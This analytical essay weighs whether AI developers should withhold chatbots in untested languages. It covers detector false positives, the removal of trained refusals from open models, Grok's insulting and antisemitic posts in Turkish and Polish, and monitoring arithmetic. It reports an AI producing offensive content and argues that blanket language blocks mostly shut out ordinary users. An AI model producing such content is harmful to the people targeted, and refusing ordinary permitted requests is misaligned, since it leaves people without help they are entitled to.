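Google released Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in stages, starting in March 2023 with English for people in the United States and Britain. It added Japanese and Korean in May and had reached more than 40 languages by July. Staging a release gives a developer time to find native speakers and fix problems before adding more languages, and in Bard's case the wait was only a few months. The dates don't show how thoroughly Google tested each language. The order of languages also suggests a risk of staging. Japanese and Korean have large markets and plenty of data, and speakers of a language with neither could wait indefinitely.

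A company that runs its own chatbot can limit it to tested languages by detecting the language of each message and declining to answer in the others. But when an untested language is rare, even an accurate detector can block more messages in other languages than in that one. Suppose the language accounts for one message in 10,000, and the detector recognises it 99% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would block 99 in that language and about 1,000 in others. The company could reduce these errors by waiting for several messages before deciding, but related languages, short messages and mixed languages would still be hard to classify.

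The block would also be more likely to stop ordinary speakers than attackers. Someone who wants advice in Lao about a fever will probably give up, while someone determined to misuse the model will look for a way around the detector.

When a model's weights are public, as Llama's are, the developer can't enforce a block on an untested language, because whoever downloads the model controls the software around it. Training the model to refuse the language would be a weak substitute, because other people can remove trained refusals, as they did with Llama 3.1. The developer could try to keep the language out of the training data, but someone could add it later with further training, and until then the model would be useless to the people who speak it. A developer worried about Lao in an open model should therefore address it before release.

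Whether withholding a model in an untested language protects people depends on what they would do without it. The evidence on this is indirect, but the rapid growth of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese on ChatGPT suggests that their speakers find it worth using. Withholding a model in Chichewa would shut out most people in Malawi, whereas nearly all Irish speakers could switch to English.

In a hypothetical case, people ask a model 100,000 health questions in an untested language. It answers 70,000 helpfully and 5,000 dangerously, and the other 25,000 answers make no difference. Withholding the model in that language is justified only if a dangerous answer does more than 14 times as much harm as a helpful one does good. That could be true for questions about drug doses but not for questions about diet. If the model is withheld and people take half their questions to another chatbot that answers 10%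 of them dangerously, they still get 5,000 dangerous answers, and they get fewer helpful ones.

The case for withholding a language is stronger when releasing it would endanger people other than those who benefit, as Burmese-language Facebook endangered the Rohingya. It is also stronger when the delay is short and the developer has hired people to test the language in the meantime. Withholding a language with no plan to test it protects the developer more than the speakers.

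### Grok in Turkish and Polish

Authorities can also act on a single language after release. On 9 July 2025, an Ankara court blocked some content from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), Grok had reportedly insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, when asked questions in Turkish. The authorities identified about 50 posts, and a minister said Turkey would ban Grok completely if necessary.

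Polskie Radio reported that Grok had also called Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, a traitor when Polish users asked it provocative questions. On the day of the Turkish ruling, Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* describes his letter as a response to Grok's antisemitic posts, while Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025) links the complaint to the insults against Polish politicians.

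These events aren't evidence that tests in Turkish or Polish would have prevented the posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that brought back old instructions and ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. The company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), lists the instructions at fault, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Neither instruction was specific to a language, so testing the update in English might have revealed the problem. But the update may not explain everything, because Agence Europe dates the discovery of the antisemitic posts to the weekend, and xAI didn't make the change until late on the Monday.

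The Turkish orders had little effect on Grok itself. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, but the order didn't cover the chatbot built into X. X hadn't enforced the order when Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* was published, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports that it still hadn't in 2026. In four other cases between February 2025 and August 2026, Turkish courts blocked at least 12 individual Grok posts. The posts concerned allegations against officials and public institutions, including favouritism in hiring, stock market manipulation and fake diplomas. Governments that can restrict a chatbot's answers in one language can use that power to hide corruption as well as to protect people.

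The European Commission's response was slower and broader. In September 2025 it sent X questions that covered the antisemitic posts, according to a press release reprinted by IT-Online. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. But the announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), focuses on sexualised images and doesn't mention the Polish posts. The case was still open in December, 17 months after Gawkowski's letter. Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

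### What monitoring can catch

Grok's replies were unusually easy to monitor because they were public. Turkish and Polish users saw them, and journalists and prosecutors could read them. When a chatbot gives someone bad advice about an overdose in a private conversation, nobody else sees it, and that person may not know the advice is bad.

The developer therefore has to look for these failures itself. If one message in 100 is a risky question, and the model answers 1% of those dangerously, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A classifier can pick out the risky questions first and cut the number to about 300, but only if it works in the language being checked.

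A modest amount of human reading would still reveal whether a model is badly unsafe in an untested language. A native speaker working five hours a week at $16 an hour could check 100 answers to risky questions each week for $80. If 10% of the answers were dangerous, she would almost certainly find some in the first week. If 1% were, she would need about three weeks to be fairly sure of finding one. The developer could show her users' conversations if those users consented, or she could put questions to the model herself.

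Monitoring after the fact is too slow for severe misuse, because banning an account doesn't take back instructions that someone has already copied. It helps most when an attacker needs many attempts and the developer notices the early ones, so the developer should screen translated text before the model's reply reaches the user.

European law now gives regulators some say over how OpenAI handles untested languages. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches. The Digital Services Act requires these risk assessments to consider linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state, but its duty to publish moderation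 figures for each language applies to platforms, not search engines. Peers also notes that the threshold for banning a service is very high, essentially a refusal to remove illegal content. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice in Latvian, the Commission would be far more likely to demand a fix than to block Latvians' access.
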